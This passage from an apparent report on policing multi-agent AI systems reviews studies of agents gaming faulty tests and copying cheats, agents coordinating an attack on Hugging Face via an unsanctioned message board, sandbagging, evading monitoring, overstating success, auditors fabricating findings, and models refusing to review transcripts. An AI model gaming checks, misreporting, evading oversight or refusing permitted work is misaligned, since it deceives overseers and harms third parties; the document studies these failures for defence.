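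Another approach would remove the central punisher. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which each agent that deals with a proven offender reduces what it allows the offender to do, in proportion to the breach, and restores full dealings after the offender makes amends. The scheme is modeled on a hunting band in which anyone, including members of the lowest status, could sanction an accomplished hunter named Cephu. No single agent controls the punishment, so a powerful offender has no single enforcer to bribe. But somebody still has to verify the breach first, and a dishonest verifier could turn the whole population against an innocent agent. We also don't know whether disapproval from other agents would change an offender's later conduct.

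### Rotation and appeal

Rotating the job would prevent one dishonest enforcer from holding power permanently, but it would not reduce the average time spent under dishonest enforcers. If a tenth of the candidates are dishonest, a permanent enforcer chosen at random has a 10 percent chance of being dishonest. With 20 terms and a new random choice for each, dishonest enforcers would serve two terms on average, and there is an 88 percent chance that they would serve at least one.

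Rotation is therefore better where the group can recover from one bad term, and worse where a single term is enough to do lasting harm, as it was under Borah's kings. Some of them emptied the shared pool almost immediately. Rotation also does not prevent bribery. In the human experiment that Muthukrishna describes, a lottery picked a new leader every round, and contributions still fell when members could offer bribes. Choosing the enforcer only after an offence might help more, because the offender would not know in advance whom to pay, but the offender could still offer a bribe once the choice was known.

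An appeal gives the accused another chance to reach an honest judge. If a bloc controls 16 percent of juries and a conviction requires two separately drawn juries to agree, the bloc has about a 3 percent chance of controlling both. This figure assumes that the juries are independent. The 42 complaints in the Grok town went to the same host that had let the crimes happen, so a second complaint to that host would have achieved nothing. An appeal also needs evidence that the first judge cannot alter, such as a copy of the log held by another organisation.

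## Cheating in large agent teams and the effect of a named safety lead

Dividing an enforcer's powers protects a group from a dishonest enforcer, but an honest one can still act too late. When AI agents can read one another's work, they may copy a cheat before anyone has checked it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often this happens in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

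### How one cheat becomes many

The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test required. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two models in Baltaji and Varshney's bribery game.

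Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid had told the teams in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and traced the increase to that sentence. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

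Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which could explain part of that gap. In later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and varied how the team had responded to it.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat and a notice that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheat | 68% |
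| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |

These figures come from three experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But rejecting a cheat clearly did not stop other agents from cheating after they saw it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves. When software applied the "rejected" label automatically, most agents copied the cheat.

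Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a method that works. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method. The agents also faced no stated individual penalty for cheating, so the experiments do not show whether a fine would have deterred them.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat in later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. A developer may therefore be able to limit later cheating by replacing agents that have seen a cheat.

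Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so Vaid's rates may soon be out of date.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated every round and 64 that were always honest, and none of the code was labelled. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

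On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. But only six of the 191 ordinary agents, or 3 percent, could have seen the planted cheat by the first of those rounds, so most of the early cheats must have had another cause. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six such teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Repairing the test would have removed this temptation, which catching the planted cheat would have left in place.

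The task also mattered a great deal. On a second problem, agents made 3,055 submissions without a single cheat.

Misconduct has also spread among many agents outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack gathered pace, over 90 percent soon took part. A developer who had picked an enforcer at random from those 533 would almost certainly have picked an agent that joined the attack.

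### Where an enforcer should sit, and how fast it must act

Vaid's results suggest that an enforcer should check work before it enters the shared record. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82 percent did once it had been accepted into the record. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their answers to. The enforcer should probably also hide rejected cheats, though Vaid did not test this.

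A single checkpoint can cover every submission, so its position may matter more than the number of enforcers. How quickly it must act depends on who can see the work. In a team of 16, the other 15 agents see an accepted cheat in the next round, and at a cheating rate of 94 percent, about 14 of them would cheat. In a network, the cheat has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The table gives the largest number of agents that one cheat could reach through a chain of copying.

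| Rounds after the cheat | Shared record, 256 agents | Six random neighbours each | Six neighbours each on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 255 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 | 255 | 186 | 36 |

An enforcer that needs three rounds to respond therefore has a much better chance on a grid than with a shared record. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34 percent of agents when links were random and 26 percent on the grid, but there were too few networks to be sure the difference was real.

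Ordinary agents can help if they speak up early. In a team record without labels, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One honest warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

### When every agent leaves safety to the others

A team can cause harm even if none of its agents cheats, because each may leave a problem for another to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All agents in a team ran the same Anthropic model, and the researchers tested five models.

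In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them to meet the first requirement, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety requirement and the cost limit.

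In the second task, they built a program to recommend 50 news articles. It was meant to limit misinformation and attract views, but these goals also conflicted because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

Teams usually chose less safety than a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. On the news task, its gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

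Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the ordinary team. The table shows the average gain in safety across the five models, in percentage points. For news, safety is the share of recommendations that were not misinformation.

| Change to the ordinary team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Published safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
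| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the news task could be due to chance. Mutual critique did not reliably help on either task, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable change combined a safety lead with a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work.

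More safety was not always better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but cost four times the limit. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the single agent's choice as their target. On the sepsis task, the safety lead and the specification together moved the team somewhat past that target, toward more safety.

### Measuring diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen it cause harm and tried to fix it. They also had it record which agents passed responsibility to someone else or argued that the harm was acceptable, and they required a quotation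 to support each finding.

Teams running Mythos Preview tested the sepsis program and discovered harm less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to try to fix it, even though each team had nine agents that could have done so.

The researchers then compared runs in which agents had behaved alike in these three respects. On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 to 3.9 points in this comparison, so the three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16 percent, which was not statistically significant. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments.

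### A lead with the power to repair but not to punish

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. Its instructions made it responsible for the finished program's safety and let it change any file, including its teammates' files. Srinivasan and colleagues do not mention any power to fine, suspend or remove a teammate. The lead was therefore more like the enforcers that corrected an idle drone in Tamang and Bora's simulation than a punisher in a public goods game.

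Giving one agent responsibility for safety worked better than giving it to all of them. When every programmer had instructions to take responsibility for safety and fix any problem, whichever part of the program it came from, the gap on the sepsis task did not close. Permission to make changes therefore does not fully explain the lead's effect. A single lead may work better because, like a single punisher who avoids second-order free riding, it cannot expect anyone else to do the job.

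A similar role helped in a third set of tasks, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

These results come from cooperative teams. A lead that can repair a teammate's work may be enough when the teammate has overlooked a problem, but an agent that cheats deliberately could undo the repair or cheat again. Nobody has yet tested a safety lead in teams like Vaid's, where a cheat can spread before the lead finds it.

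### How reliably AI can judge AI

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so an enforcer will often have to rely on AI to find misconduct. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) and about 80 percent of sandbagging (an agent hiding its abilities).

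The transcripts came from a dataset by the research organisation METR. METR (2025) cautions that the dataset contains few natural examples of misconduct and that these lack variety, so auditors might do worse on real work. Two recent models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, though Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals.

A 5 percent false positive rate is a serious problem when misconduct is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe overstatements of success in about the same share. If 200 of 10,000 sessions involve misconduct, an auditor that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 160 sessions with misconduct and 490 without. About three quarters of its accusations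 will be false.

Such an auditor could still deter cheating. If the enforcer in the five-player game checked every member with this accuracy, a fine above 6.7 points would deter free riding, compared with a fine above 5 points if the checks were perfectly accurate. But it would be unfair to expel an agent based only on the auditor's finding. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet for catching nearly every case.

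Training can also make an auditor accuse too readily. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that auditors rewarded for alarming findings learned to fabricate them, much as a punisher who keeps the fines has a reason to punish the innocent. They kept false alarms low by including innocent models in training and having a judge compare pairs of investigations.

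### Enforcers that share blind spots

A second auditor could check the first one's accusations, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If each has the same error rate, p, and r is the correlation between their errors, it becomes

chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

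This correlation comes from an experiment in which 15 models judged factual claims and simple classifiers read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies these values to two auditors with the accuracy from the previous example. Correlations in real audits may differ.

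| Correlation between errors | Guilty sessions both miss, out of 200 | Innocent sessions both flag, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8 | 25 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 16 | 146 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 20 | 192 |

Pairing models from different families helps a little in this example, but the models in each pair are still far from independent. In Gorbett and colleagues' own tests, the benefit was small and inconsistent. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for models from different families. With another type of classifier, the same-family pairs did slightly better.

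Adding more judges does not solve the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading models from seven families together provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes. A policing jury of nine such models could therefore be much less reliable than its size suggests, even if nobody had captured it.

An enforcer running the same model as the agents it polices might miss cheating because it would make the same mistake, or excuse it because it finds the same reasoning convincing. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing without question, which may be a sign of the second problem. But most of those agents ran a different OpenAI model, so this does not show that Sol favoured its own copies. Hall and Thompson leave open whether auditors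 favour models from their own company.

An enforcer can recognize misconduct by agents that run the same model it does. Vaid's AI reviewer ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents that cheated, and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Those cheats broke an explicit rule in code that the reviewer could read, so they were probably easier to recognize than a subtle deception. Where possible, a developer could pair an AI reviewer with an ordinary software check, such as a hidden test, which is less likely than a second language model to repeat the reviewer's mistakes.
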